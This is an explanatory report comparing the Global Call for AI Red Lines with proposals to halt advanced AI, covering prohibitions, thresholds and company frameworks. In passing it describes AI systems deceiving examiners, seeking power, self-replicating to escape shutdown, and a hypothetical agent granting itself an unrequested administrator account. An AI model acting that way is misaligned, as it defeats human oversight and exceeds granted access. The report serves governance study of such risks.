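# The Global Call for AI Red Lines as an alternative to halting AI development until safety is proven

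## The call and the halt proposals it is compared with

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is an open letter to the world's governments, published on 22 September 2025. Its signatories want an international agreement on red lines, which are specific prohibitions on AI uses, behaviours or capabilities that the parties judge too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Other campaigners want a broader measure called a conditional halt, which would stop development of the most advanced AI until a stated condition is met, usually that someone has shown the technology to be safe. Both camps worry that companies are building more capable systems faster than anyone is learning to control them, but they disagree about what the rules should be in the meantime.

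### The launch and the signatories

Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace laureate who runs the news site Rappler, announced the call at the UN's high-level meeting for its eightieth anniversary. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists three organisers: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records an earlier call for red lines, made in March 2024 by the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton at a dialogue between scientists in Beijing.

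The four-paragraph letter lists dangers that include engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children. The signatories add that some advanced systems have already shown deceptive behaviour, that companies are giving these systems more autonomy despite this, and that people may soon struggle to keep meaningful control of them. The extreme case is usually called loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system.

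The call ends by urging governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make those lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It does not define these terms. "Operational" presumably means precise enough for an inspector or a court to apply, and enforcement means that a breach has consequences. The call also says earlier that the lines must be verifiable, meaning that each party to the agreement can check whether the others are complying.

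Read strictly, this is a great deal to ask in fifteen months, and the organisers' own plan was more modest. On the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, their suggested steps for the end of 2026 are a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. One can square the plan with the letter by counting a political declaration as the "agreement", but a declaration would hardly come with robust enforcement. (On 24 November 2026, as Euronews reported in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), the UN Secretary-General was still asking states for safeguards within a year.)

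The call insists on government action because its organisers doubt that companies' own promises are enough. At the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, leading developers pledged to set thresholds beyond which they would regard a model's risks as intolerable. In their launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the organisers object that nothing prevents a company from setting its thresholds too high, or from setting none, and that more careful companies then lose ground to the others. CeSIA took a similar view of a later set of promises. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026 and promised shutdown mechanisms, the group complained that the document lacked enforcement power.

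At the launch, the organisers counted more than 200 prominent people and more than 70 organisations supporting the letter. In July 2026 the website listed over 300 people and over 90 organisations. Heads of state, ministers and Nobel laureates lead the list, but three other groups matter more for judging the proposal.

Some signatories work for companies that the red lines would bind. They include Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind; and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. They signed as individuals, and their employers did not sign.

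The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Shanghai AI Research Institute also signed the call, as did Z.ai, a Chinese company that develops large language models. Unlike Z.ai, the American laboratories did not sign as companies.

Some signatories of the call would go further than red lines. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The AI company Conjecture also signed, and its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had signed a pause letter in 2023. The wider movement has continued to campaign. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*, reported that the French group Pause IA had called a march for 14 November 2026, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand a treaty that would stop the AI race.

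Such a broad list of signatories shows that the idea has wide appeal, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would accept in a treaty. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, published his reservations. In *AI red lines*, he wrote that he could not fully endorse the word "soon" in the letter's forecast and saw current models differently, but that he signed anyway because the world had done too little about the risks.

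### What the organisers left out

The letter does not specify any red lines. On the website, the organisers offer a definition close to the one given above and examples such as a ban on delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI. They say that the campaign endorses no specific red line, that scientists and diplomats must work out the wording together, and that the website's answers may not match every signatory's views. Signatories have therefore agreed that there should be red lines, but have not committed to any particular ones.

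The examples come under two headings, uses and behaviours. A red line on use forbids people to apply AI to a given end, such as social scoring, in which a state or company rates citizens by their conduct. A red line on behaviour requires a system to be designed so that it never does a certain thing, even when someone tells it to. The organisers describe behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which slightly confuses what a system is able to do with what it actually does. A rule about ability needs a capability threshold, a measured level of dangerous ability at which the rule takes effect, regardless of how anyone uses the system.

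The call left its red lines open as a way of getting agreement. The organisers describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which rival states can agree. In holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the executive director of CeSIA, similarly says that nations that cannot yet agree on what they want to do with AI can at least agree on what it must never do. Gizmodo mocked the call with the headline *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. The mockery has some merit, because nobody can tell from the letter whether any two signatories have the same prohibition in mind, and states would have to bargain over particular prohibitions.

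A year later, two of the organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, made a more specific appeal by joining the event series AI Safety Connect in its *Statement on RSI 2026*. The statement, published on 24 September 2026, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems.

The organisers also deliberately left out the word "extinction", although many of the scientists who signed the call have warned of it. When a reader of the launch post regretted the omission, they replied that they had hesitated for a long time, but that the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing, and they wanted the broadest and most influential coalition they could get. They referred instead to losing meaningful human control, which they regard as the precursor to most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. Early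 signatories had told them that this was more concrete for policymakers.

This wording seems sensible, because loss of control would come before extinction and one can at least begin to say what evidence of it would look like. Another reader asked about a related gap, wondering why the website's examples did not include superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bans on particular weapons or on self-replication might do little to restrain such a system. The organisers answered that a red line must also cover the precursors of superintelligence, and that this was why they had listed self-improvement. Superintelligence itself stayed off the list, although it is the subject of the best-known halt proposal of 2025.

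### Two proposals for a halt

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised both halt proposals that this report compares with the call.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not do so quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Developers were to build powerful systems only once they were "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That phrase is the language of criminal trials, but the footnote supporting it cites a milder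 international principle, that AI should pose no unreasonable safety risk.

The signatories presented the condition as a principle for all powerful AI, but they did not state that the pause must last until developers meet it. The 2023 letter is therefore a conditional halt in spirit, but the only length it sets for the pause is a minimum of six months.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is stricter and much shorter. It appeared on 22 October 2025, exactly one month after the red-lines call, and had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, with no time limit, until researchers broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The demand for public support is largely separate from evidence of safety, so without that support the prohibition would stand even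 if every expert believed superintelligence was safe.

How much the statement would stop depends on what counts as superintelligence, which the institute has described in two ways. The statement's own page describes it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. A developer would reach the press release's level sooner, perhaps by years.

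Signatories disagree about what kind of rule they signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called the statement a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded CHAI, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The wording allows both readings. The statement works as a safety standard if developers can meet its condition and as a ban if they cannot, and much of the dispute over halts is about whether they can.

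The three texts have many supporters in common. Bengio, Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoğlu signed all of them. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, argued for red lines at a UN side event in the week of the launch. *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that he said "certain systems should not be built or deployed". The four signatories evidently see no contradiction in asking for both red lines and a halt, but that does not show that the two kinds of rule would achieve the same thing.

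### What each kind of rule assumes

The clearest difference between the two approaches is what a developer may do before anyone has shown whether a new system is safe. A halt forbids development of that class of AI until safety is proven, much as a pharmaceutical company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has accepted its evidence. A list of prohibitions allows development unless the system or its use is on the list, much as airline passengers may carry anything on board that is not on the list of banned items.

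A halt and a simple prohibition put the burden of proof on different parties. Whoever bears it must produce the evidence, and loses if the evidence is missing. Someone who claims on insurance for a stolen bicycle, for example, usually has to show that they owned one. Without a receipt or photograph, the insurer may refuse to pay, even though nobody has shown that the claim is false. A halt puts developers in the claimant's position, whereas under a prohibition in its simplest form the regulator must show that a developer has crossed the line.

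The burden of proof matters more for AI than for a technology that engineers understand well. If nobody can yet show that a very capable system is safe, requiring proof halts development until someone can, so campaigners who want signatures from ministers and company scientists have reason not to demand it. But the same lack of understanding also weakens simple prohibitions, because a system may have a forbidden ability that no test has found. Under a rule that permits by default, that lack of evidence favours the developer.

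Rules also differ in when they apply. An ex ante rule applies before a system is built or released, as a driving test comes before driving alone. An ex post rule penalises people after a breach or after harm, as a speeding fine does. The organisers of the call plainly want red lines to work ex ante, as a halt would, rather than let developers build freely and answer for the consequences later. Segerie said that the aim was to prevent large and possibly irreversible harms, and that reacting after a major incident would be too late.

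Some prohibitions can be applied without much evidence from anyone. A government can forbid its generals to hand launch authority to a machine, and no theory of how the machine works is needed to tell whether they have done so. A ban on developing a system that people could not shut down is harder to apply, because someone has to find out beforehand whether people could shut down the planned system. The letter does not specify who. On the website, the organisers suggest that national regulators should license advanced AI systems and conduct mandatory safety audits. A company that needs a licence is in much the same position as one that wants to sell a new medicine.

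## What the proposed red lines would forbid

The campaign endorses no particular red line, but the questions and answers on *Global Call for AI Red Lines* give ten examples of prohibitions that its organisers think could command broad international consensus. Six concern uses of AI and four concern AI behaviours. The organisers seldom say who would have to comply, but the forbidden act usually makes this clear. For example, a ban on giving a machine launch authority would apply to governments, and a ban on building a system that nobody can switch off would apply to developers. In the table, "release" means putting a system into service, which the organisers call deployment.

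| Line | What it would forbid | Who must comply | Stage | Precedent cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Giving AI launch authority or critical command decisions | Nuclear-armed states | Use | US–China agreement of 2024 |
| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability | Armed forces and anyone else who fields them | Release and use | None |
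| Mass surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance by means of AI | Governments and companies | Use | UNESCO recommendation of 2021 |
| Impersonation | Systems that pass for human without disclosing that they are AI | Companies that offer them, and their users | Release and use | None |
| Children's safety | Making child sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative contact with minors | Users, and providers of systems for children | Use, with checks before and after release | None |
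| Mass persuasion | Systems that out-persuade human experts and serve to manipulate large populations | Whoever deploys them | Release | None |
| Cyberattack | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Developers | Release | None |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Systems that help people develop such weapons | Developers and deployers | Release | Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions |
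| Self-replication and self-improvement | Systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation | Developers | Development and release | Consensus of Chinese and American scientists |
| Termination | Systems that people cannot stop at once after losing control of them | Developers | Development | Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018 |

The five precedents differ considerably in strength. The weapons line rests on two treaties, although governments negotiated both long before software could help anyone make a pathogen. UNESCO's recommendation does not bind the 193 states that adopted it. The nuclear line rests on an understanding between two presidents. For the last two lines, which would restrain developers most, the organisers cite only scientists, other experts and civil society groups.

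A red line is supposed to hold under any circumstances, yet several of the organisers' examples allow exceptions. An army may field an autonomous weapon if people keep meaningful control of it, a company may release a hacking agent if the release is controlled, and a chatbot may sound exactly like a person if the user knows what it is. The definition still holds if the condition is part of the forbidden act, so that undisclosed impersonation, for example, is always forbidden. In practice, though, a developer would treat such a line as conditional permission, and how much it restrains anyone would depend on the condition. Disclosure is easy to check, whereas meaningful control of a weapon is a matter of degree.

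Only the last two lines apply to development. A laboratory would break them by building the system, even if it never let anyone outside use it, so they are the closest on the list to a halt. The organisers also argue that companies already apply red lines on behaviours, and their example is a conditional halt at one company for one kind of ability. If a model reaches a critical level of ability in cyberattack, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

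### Uses, behaviours and abilities

If a police chief orders staff to run AI on a city's cameras to follow everyone who attends a protest, and the system does so as instructed, the chief has crossed a red line on use. A homeowner, by contrast, might ask an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to help keep the house secure, and the agent might start tracking the neighbours even though the homeowner requested nothing improper. A red line on behaviour would require the developer to build an agent that will not track the neighbours, even if the homeowner later tells it to.

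Both cases adapt examples from *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article the organisers published on the OECD's AI policy site. Stuart Russell and eight colleagues had drawn the same distinction for the World Economic Forum in 2025, in *AI red lines: the opportunities and challenges of setting limits*. They expect governments to enforce lines on use mostly after a violation, so the police chief would face a penalty. Lines on behaviour could also involve design requirements set in advance, and the agent's developer might have to satisfy a regulator before selling it.

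The website explains behaviours as what AI systems "can do", but in the OECD.AI article the organisers mostly mean what a system must never do. The first is like a ban on building cars that can reach 200 kilometres an hour, which would apply even to a car nobody drives, while the second is like a speed limit, which a car breaks only when someone drives it too fast.

Three of the website's four behaviour lines are rules about ability. The cyberattack line covers agents capable of disrupting infrastructure, the self-replication line covers systems capable of copying themselves, and the termination line concerns whether people can stop a system. Only the weapons line, on systems that facilitate weapons development, is mainly about what a system does. The website lists the ban on impersonation under uses, although a chatbot might tell a lonely customer that it is human without anyone having instructed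 it to. The OECD.AI article more sensibly lists impersonation twice, with one rule that forbids people to direct a system to mimic someone and another that requires the system never to claim to be a real person.

It matters whether the self-replication line restricts ability or behaviour. The line would ban systems capable of copying themselves without human authorisation, but a system that can copy itself with permission can presumably also do it without. A rule on ability would therefore bar every system that can copy itself, including one that always asks first. A rule on behaviour would allow that system if the developer could show that it would always ask. This second reading gives developers more freedom but requires evidence that is much harder to get, because a system that asked a thousand times in testing might still not ask the next time.

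### Where the examples came from

Apart from the weapons treaties, the organisers' oldest source for their examples is the Universal Guidelines for AI, which hundreds of experts and dozens of civil society organisations supported in 2018. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, write that the guidelines prohibited secret profiling and social scoring, and urged a "Termination Obligation" for systems no longer under human control. Rotenberg's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, counts the guidelines among its earlier initiatives.

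The campaign bases its termination line on that obligation but has changed it considerably. The 2018 duty requires whoever is responsible for a system to shut it down once control has failed, whereas the campaign's line forbids developers to build a system that cannot be shut down. The ban can be argued from the duty, since nobody can carry out a duty to shut down such a system. Still, a person could easily have endorsed the 2018 duty without accepting a ban on development.

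The second source is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It came out of the March 2024 Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together leading scientists from China and the West. The statement's five red lines cover autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and deception. The scientists already mixed limits on ability with limits on behaviour, writing that no system "should be able to" copy itself, but that none "should take actions" to increase its power unduly.

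The 2024 IDAIS list differs from the campaign's in two ways. It would forbid any system that could copy or improve itself without human approval "and assistance", so people would have to take some part in the work, and it counts building a new system of similar or greater ability as copying. The campaign's version requires only authorisation, so a manager's signature on a fully automated research programme might be enough. That is a large concession if the worry is that systems will improve faster than anyone can follow.

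The campaign's ten examples also leave out power seeking and deception. Dropping power seeking is understandable, because the organisers themselves use it as their example of a line that is hard to define. Omitting deception is stranger, because the IDAIS rule against it protects the other lines. Under that rule, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would, or could, cross those lines. A system that can fool its examiners can pass any test of whether it would cross them.

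Russell and colleagues proposed nine behavioural lines for discussion, without necessarily recommending them as law. Five resemble the campaign's examples: self-replication, breaking into computers, advice on weapons of mass destruction, impersonation and surveillance. The others would forbid a system to attack people physically (except, possibly, in authorised military operations), defame them, disclose their private information or discriminate against them. Russell and colleagues wanted each line to be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, but admitted that some of their own did not meet these criteria. Defamation and discrimination, for example, mean different things in different legal systems. Neither appears among the campaign's ten examples, which fits the organisers' search for a lowest common denominator.

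### What the workshops agreed on

The organisers held six workshops in five countries in the campaign's first six months. They report that the same six domains "surfaced independently" at every one: loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, children's safety, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

One of these workshops took place in London on 4 December 2025, at a conference called the Athens Roundtable. The workshop's report, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, lists seven domains instead of the campaign's six. It combines manipulation with children's safety, keeps the other four, and adds one for autonomous control of critical infrastructure and one for human rights and justice. An annex lists children's safety separately, which makes eight. The campaign's six domains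 leave no obvious place for mass surveillance, which is one of its own example red lines.

How much the agreement proves depends on who took part. The Future Society, which had helped to launch the campaign, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries in what it calls curated groups. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and spoke privately on condition that nobody would be quoted by name. Its staff analysed the transcripts using a software platform. The session built explicitly on the Global Call, and the organisers asked participants to identify risks that should never be permitted. By then the campaign had published its own examples.

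"Independently" is therefore too strong. The workshops show that people who work on AI governance in a fair number of countries have similar fears, which is useful to a diplomat drawing up an agenda. They are poor evidence of the views of people who doubt that red lines are needed, since such people had less reason to be invited or to come. Researchers from American companies and from companies in "the East" attended some of the workshops, but the organisers do not list the American or Chinese government among those represented.

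People who agree that a domain needs a red line can also disagree about where to draw it. The Future Society notes that the specific lines in its report gathered notable support but not full consensus. On children's safety, some participants wanted strict bans, while others warned that broad restrictions could violate children's right to free expression. On weapons, participants pointed out how hard it is to verify that a human approving a machine's decisions isn't just rubber-stamping them.

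Many of the lines discussed in London went well beyond the website's examples. Participants proposed an outright ban on systems that update their own weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds) in real time. They also wanted to bar advanced models from controlling the hardware they run on and from using large financial services, and to bar any AI from deciding criminal sentences.

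In two cases, participants in London turned a rule about use into a rule about ability. The website's persuasion line applies only when a system out-persuades experts and someone uses it to manipulate large populations. The participants would have barred a system from public release once it proved able to shift beliefs on a scale that threatened many users' autonomy, whatever anyone intended to do with it. The website's line on child sexual abuse material forbids people to generate it with AI, whereas participants wanted publicly available systems to be unable to produce it. A company might meet the website's version by policing its customers, but to meet the stricter one it would have to alter the model or withhold it.

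### What twenty jurisdictions already forbid

If states already had similar prohibitions, negotiators could start from those. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* and concluded that existing law largely could not provide the basis for an agreement. They examined jurisdictions that matter to the AI market or to AI diplomacy but have no frontier developer of their own, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the European Union, which they counted as one jurisdiction. One of the five researchers works for The Future Society, one of the campaign's organisers, though the finding does not support the campaign's case.

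The team searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and pending bills up to 30 July 2026, and took each provision from the original text. A language model helped find and classify much of the material. A researcher checked every record against its source, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. The team chose the sample deliberately rather than at random, and warns against generalising from it.

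Of the 127 prohibitions they found, 90 (71 per cent) forbid a use, 24 (19 per cent) forbid a capability, and 13 forbid a harmful outcome, however it comes about. About half of the prohibitions on use are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capability. About half of the prohibitions on use name some way of detecting a breach, compared with two fifths of those on capability.

Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 per cent do not specify who would detect a breach. Among the rest, more than half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14 per cent, about eight prohibitions, name an outside monitor. The absolute bans, which most resemble red lines, are less likely than the conditional ones to name a method of detection, and 27 of the 39 name none.

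Schwab and colleagues see a mismatch between these prohibitions and the international debate, which they think concentrates on capabilities and on making developers show before release that a model lacks a dangerous one. They describe the Global Call as built around capability categories, which is not quite fair, since six of the ten examples on its website appear under uses. They are more convincing about the mismatch in subject matter. Only 43 per cent of the prohibitions fall within the campaign's six domains. One concerns CBRN weapons and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. More of them concern loss of control, but nearly three quarters of those come from the United Arab Emirates, and jurisdictions approach the subject quite differently. For example, India requires human approval for critical autonomous actions, while New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a working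 kill switch in an assessment framework.

Prohibitions are most common where the law already forbade the underlying conduct. A legislature that has outlawed child abuse images can extend the offence to AI-generated ones with a short amendment, but it has no existing statute to amend when it wants to ban models that have a certain ability.

Some of the gaps come from the method. The team left out defence and national security, so the mapping doesn't cover nuclear command or autonomous weapons. It also counted only rules directed at general-purpose AI or the harms particular to it. A country may have no AI rule on biological weapons and still imprison anyone who builds one with a chatbot's help, so the gap in prohibitions on use is probably smaller than the figures suggest. But such a law would not specify for the chatbot's developer what the model must be unable to do, and none of the 127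 prohibitions sets a level of model ability at which it takes effect.

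## How a prohibition becomes a threshold that can be tested

A treaty can ban, in one sentence, AI systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, but an inspector applying that ban to a particular model needs to know what to measure and which results would break the rule. Advocates of red lines have suggested how to choose lines that an inspector could apply and how to make the others more precise.

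### Three tests for a good line

In their World Economic Forum article, Russell and colleagues list three properties a red line should ideally have. Clarity means the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means a violation would cause severe harm and clearly breach society's norms. Universality means the line applies the same way across contexts, countries and times.

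They add that a line will improve safety engineering only if it is hard to comply with, requiring far more than a simple filter on a model's outputs. This can conflict with the need for clarity, because the lines that are easiest to check often demand little. For example, a developer could mostly comply with a ban on undisclosed impersonation by having its chatbot open every conversation with a notice that it is a machine.

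Self-replication does well on all three tests. The organisers of the call point out in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* that it involves identifiable actions and outcomes, so an inspector can look for a second copy of the system running where nobody put one. Russell and colleagues consider it unacceptable because it undermines human control, particularly if the copies help a system to escape shutdown. Unlike defamation, it means the same thing in every country. One reader who commented on the call at Marcus's newsletter doubted that anyone could write clear and enforceable lines, but thought self-replication might be an exception, though one the reader expected to cover only a small part of the total risk.

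A ban on advice about weapons of mass destruction is hard to turn into a testable threshold. Nearly everyone agrees that such advice is unacceptable, but Russell and colleagues concede that it is difficult to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A page on how nerve agents affect the body may help a doctor, add nothing to what a toxicologist already knows, and be useless to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

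Versions of the prohibition also differ in how much help they forbid. The campaign's example covers systems that "facilitate" weapons development, while the scientists at IDAIS wrote that no system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design such weapons. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the Secretary-General said that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Taken literally, his version would forbid any help at all.

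Participants in the London workshop suggested two ways to make lines like this testable. The Future Society reports that the first would forbid models to produce formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences that could be used to make such weapons. An inspector could check for these outputs, but a strict reading would also cover many ordinary industrial chemicals. The second, proposed for the line on manipulation, is to run uplift studies, which compare what people achieve alone, what they achieve with an AI system's help, and what the system achieves by itself. The same design would suit weapons if the researchers used harmless stand-in tasks. It would replace "facilitate" with a number, such as how many more novices complete a laboratory procedure when a model helps them. Someone would still have to set the threshold and choose which novices to test.

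### Narrowing the grey area

The organisers describe a general procedure for making a vague line testable. Policymakers, regulators and experts first define which behaviour is definitely acceptable and which is definitely unacceptable. They then assign cases in the grey area to one side or the other until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. Developers then bear the burden of proving that their systems will not cross the line. Courts clarify words such as "negligent" in much the same way, but usually only after someone has been hurt.

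The organisers' example of a hard case is power-seeking, which the IDAIS scientists had described as a system "unduly" increasing its power and influence. That description leaves unclear whether a persuasive answer would count, or an agent that gathers more computing power to reach a harmless goal set by its user. As a first attempt, the organisers suggest forbidding any action that substantially increases the system's ability to achieve goals in future.

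Suppose a company gives an agent the job of cutting its computing bill. It would be acceptable for the agent to read the usage records and recommend switching off idle servers. It would be unacceptable for it to create an administrator account for itself without being asked and keep it after the job is done. A less clear case is the agent renting twenty extra servers for an hour, within its budget, to run an analysis. The organisers' definition sensibly makes this acceptable, because once the agent has given the servers back, it can do no more than it could before.

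A harder case is an agent that writes itself notes on the company's systems so that it can work faster next month. Those notes might well give it a substantially greater ability to achieve goals, but most customers would want them. The drafters would need an exception for gains that the user has approved, or a list of forbidden gains such as money, access rights and computing power. The organisers allow for a list of special cases.

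A list is easier to test than a definition, but it goes out of date, and a capable system may find a route to power that nobody listed. Participants in London worried that a model could get around controls on its resources by persuading people to acquire more for it. The general definition would cover that, but people would disagree about what "substantially" means.

### Whether an arbitrary line can work

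The campaign's website lists its examples without setting boundaries of this kind, and habryka, a critic on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, objected to them largely for that reason. "None of these lines seem very red to me," he wrote in reply to Segerie in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, the thread where Segerie publishes short notes.

A red line, as habryka defines it, is an identifiable threshold that triggers drastic regulatory action when crossed. He could not find one in the examples. Governments already use AI for mass surveillance, many systems already pass for human, and current models arguably already cross the weapons line by giving a little help. On self-replication, he saw models improving steadily on the relevant tests, with no point at which everyone would naturally agree to stop.

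He also made up three red lines, which would prohibit AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial fraction of the population, systems that communicate inaccurate things, and systems that take water from communities short of it. He thought all three were terrible policies, but he could not say what distinguished them from the campaign's examples, and he had trouble thinking of any AI regulation that wouldn't fit the format.

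Segerie conceded that lines on behaviour have a problematic grey zone. He also explained why the call names no particular line: the team was unsure about the wording, he thought some versions would do more harm than good, and including one would probably have killed the project. But he denied that a threshold has to sit at a natural break. In the nuclear and aerospace industries, he wrote, the red line is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and "You could have added a zero or removed one." What mattered to him was having a threshold at all. (His figure is loose for aviation, where regulators limit the catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to about one in a billion flight hours, but his argument doesn't depend on it.)

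Segerie is right that a threshold can be arbitrary and still work. A driver's reactions don't change suddenly between 50 and 51 kilometres an hour, but speed limits work because everyone measures speed in the same way. A limit of 1 in 10,000 likewise depends on some method of estimating the chance of an accident, which engineers can attempt for a reactor from the failure rates of its parts. "Facilitates the development of weapons" has no scale on which to set a threshold. So habryka's objection holds against most of the examples as the website words them, but it is weaker wherever somebody supplies a scale, as an uplift study would.

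His invented red lines are a weaker objection than they seem, because they would fail the three tests. People disagree about whether losing jobs to machines is unacceptable, water scarcity varies by place, and no system that answers questions could avoid every inaccuracy. A negotiator who used the tests would have a reason to keep the line against self-replication and drop these.

Segerie also suggested that the treaty text needn't contain the measurements. A technical body could set them and revise them as the science changed. That would help keep lists up to date, but it would leave much of the decision about which models are legal to the technical body.

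He also offered some stricter lines, one of which nearly matches the scientific condition in the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence. So at least one leader of the campaign is willing to call a conditional halt a red line.

### The claim that models had already replicated

There has also been a public dispute over self-replication. In December 2024, nine months before the call, researchers published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. Their criterion was successful self-replication without human assistance, which they called an early signal of rogue AI. If that criterion is right and their result is sound, models had already crossed this line when the organisers proposed it.

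Segerie took the paper as evidence that self-replication is possible in principle, but said current systems were not capable enough to do it at full scale on the internet. A reader of the launch post objected that a broad ban might cover evolutionary algorithms, an old and harmless technique in which a program copies and varies candidate solutions to a problem. The essay *Smokey, this is not Nam* describes how debate about the paper soon turned to whether the result counted and which definition should apply, when the useful question was what constraints should change.

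Part of the problem is that "self-replication" covers several abilities. The essay describes a dangerous system as one that can copy itself, set up the computers it needs, and keep running without continuous human intent. A system that copies its files between two machines supplied by its testers has shown only the first ability, so readers who are alarmed by the experiment and readers who are sceptical of it can both be right.

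The grey-area procedure would help here. A copy made on a tester's own machine, at the tester's request, could count as acceptable, and a copy that starts up on a stranger's server without anyone's knowledge as unacceptable. An inspector could test the steps in between separately, for example whether the system can obtain its own weights or acquire a machine that nobody gave it. The IDAIS scientists had asked in March 2024 for ways to test their lines before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. The argument over the paper arose because the result came before the definition.

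OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" among the areas where the company is still working out threats and tests. OpenAI had therefore set no threshold for the line that does best on the three tests.

### Borrowing the companies' thresholds

OpenAI has thresholds for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. The lower threshold, High, covers abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. The upper one, Critical, covers abilities that could open unprecedented new routes. Segerie proposes to harmonise thresholds like these across companies by comparing the published policies, merging their definitions and holding every advanced developer to the result. Campaigners could then tell governments that the industry already accepts the minimum.

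He would start with AI that automates AI research. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold there if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or if it causes a generational improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3. A step of that size would have to take four weeks instead of about twenty.

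Under its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling combines the computing power developers use for training with improvements in their methods. Anthropic estimated that it grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The threshold was two years of such growth within one year, or roughly a thousandfold (35 times 35).

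Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, but Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework that contains it.

The two definitions would be harder to merge than they seem, because they differ in more than the size of the speed-up, which appears to be fivefold in one and twofold in the other. OpenAI measures the weeks between model generations, while Anthropic measured computing power. Anthropic's threshold could take effect on a projection, but OpenAI's requires months of sustained acceleration. Read literally, Anthropic's could also take effect because a company had bought many chips, whereas OpenAI's requires the model itself to cause the speed-up. Any minimum that every developer already supports would presumably be close to the laxest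 version of each element.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's threshold would take effect too late and is impossible to measure. If "several months" means six, a developer could make 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the threshold took effect, which the essay rounds to three years. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement. According to the essay, outside bodies evaluated its GPT-5.5 model for the other kinds of ability but not for self-improvement.

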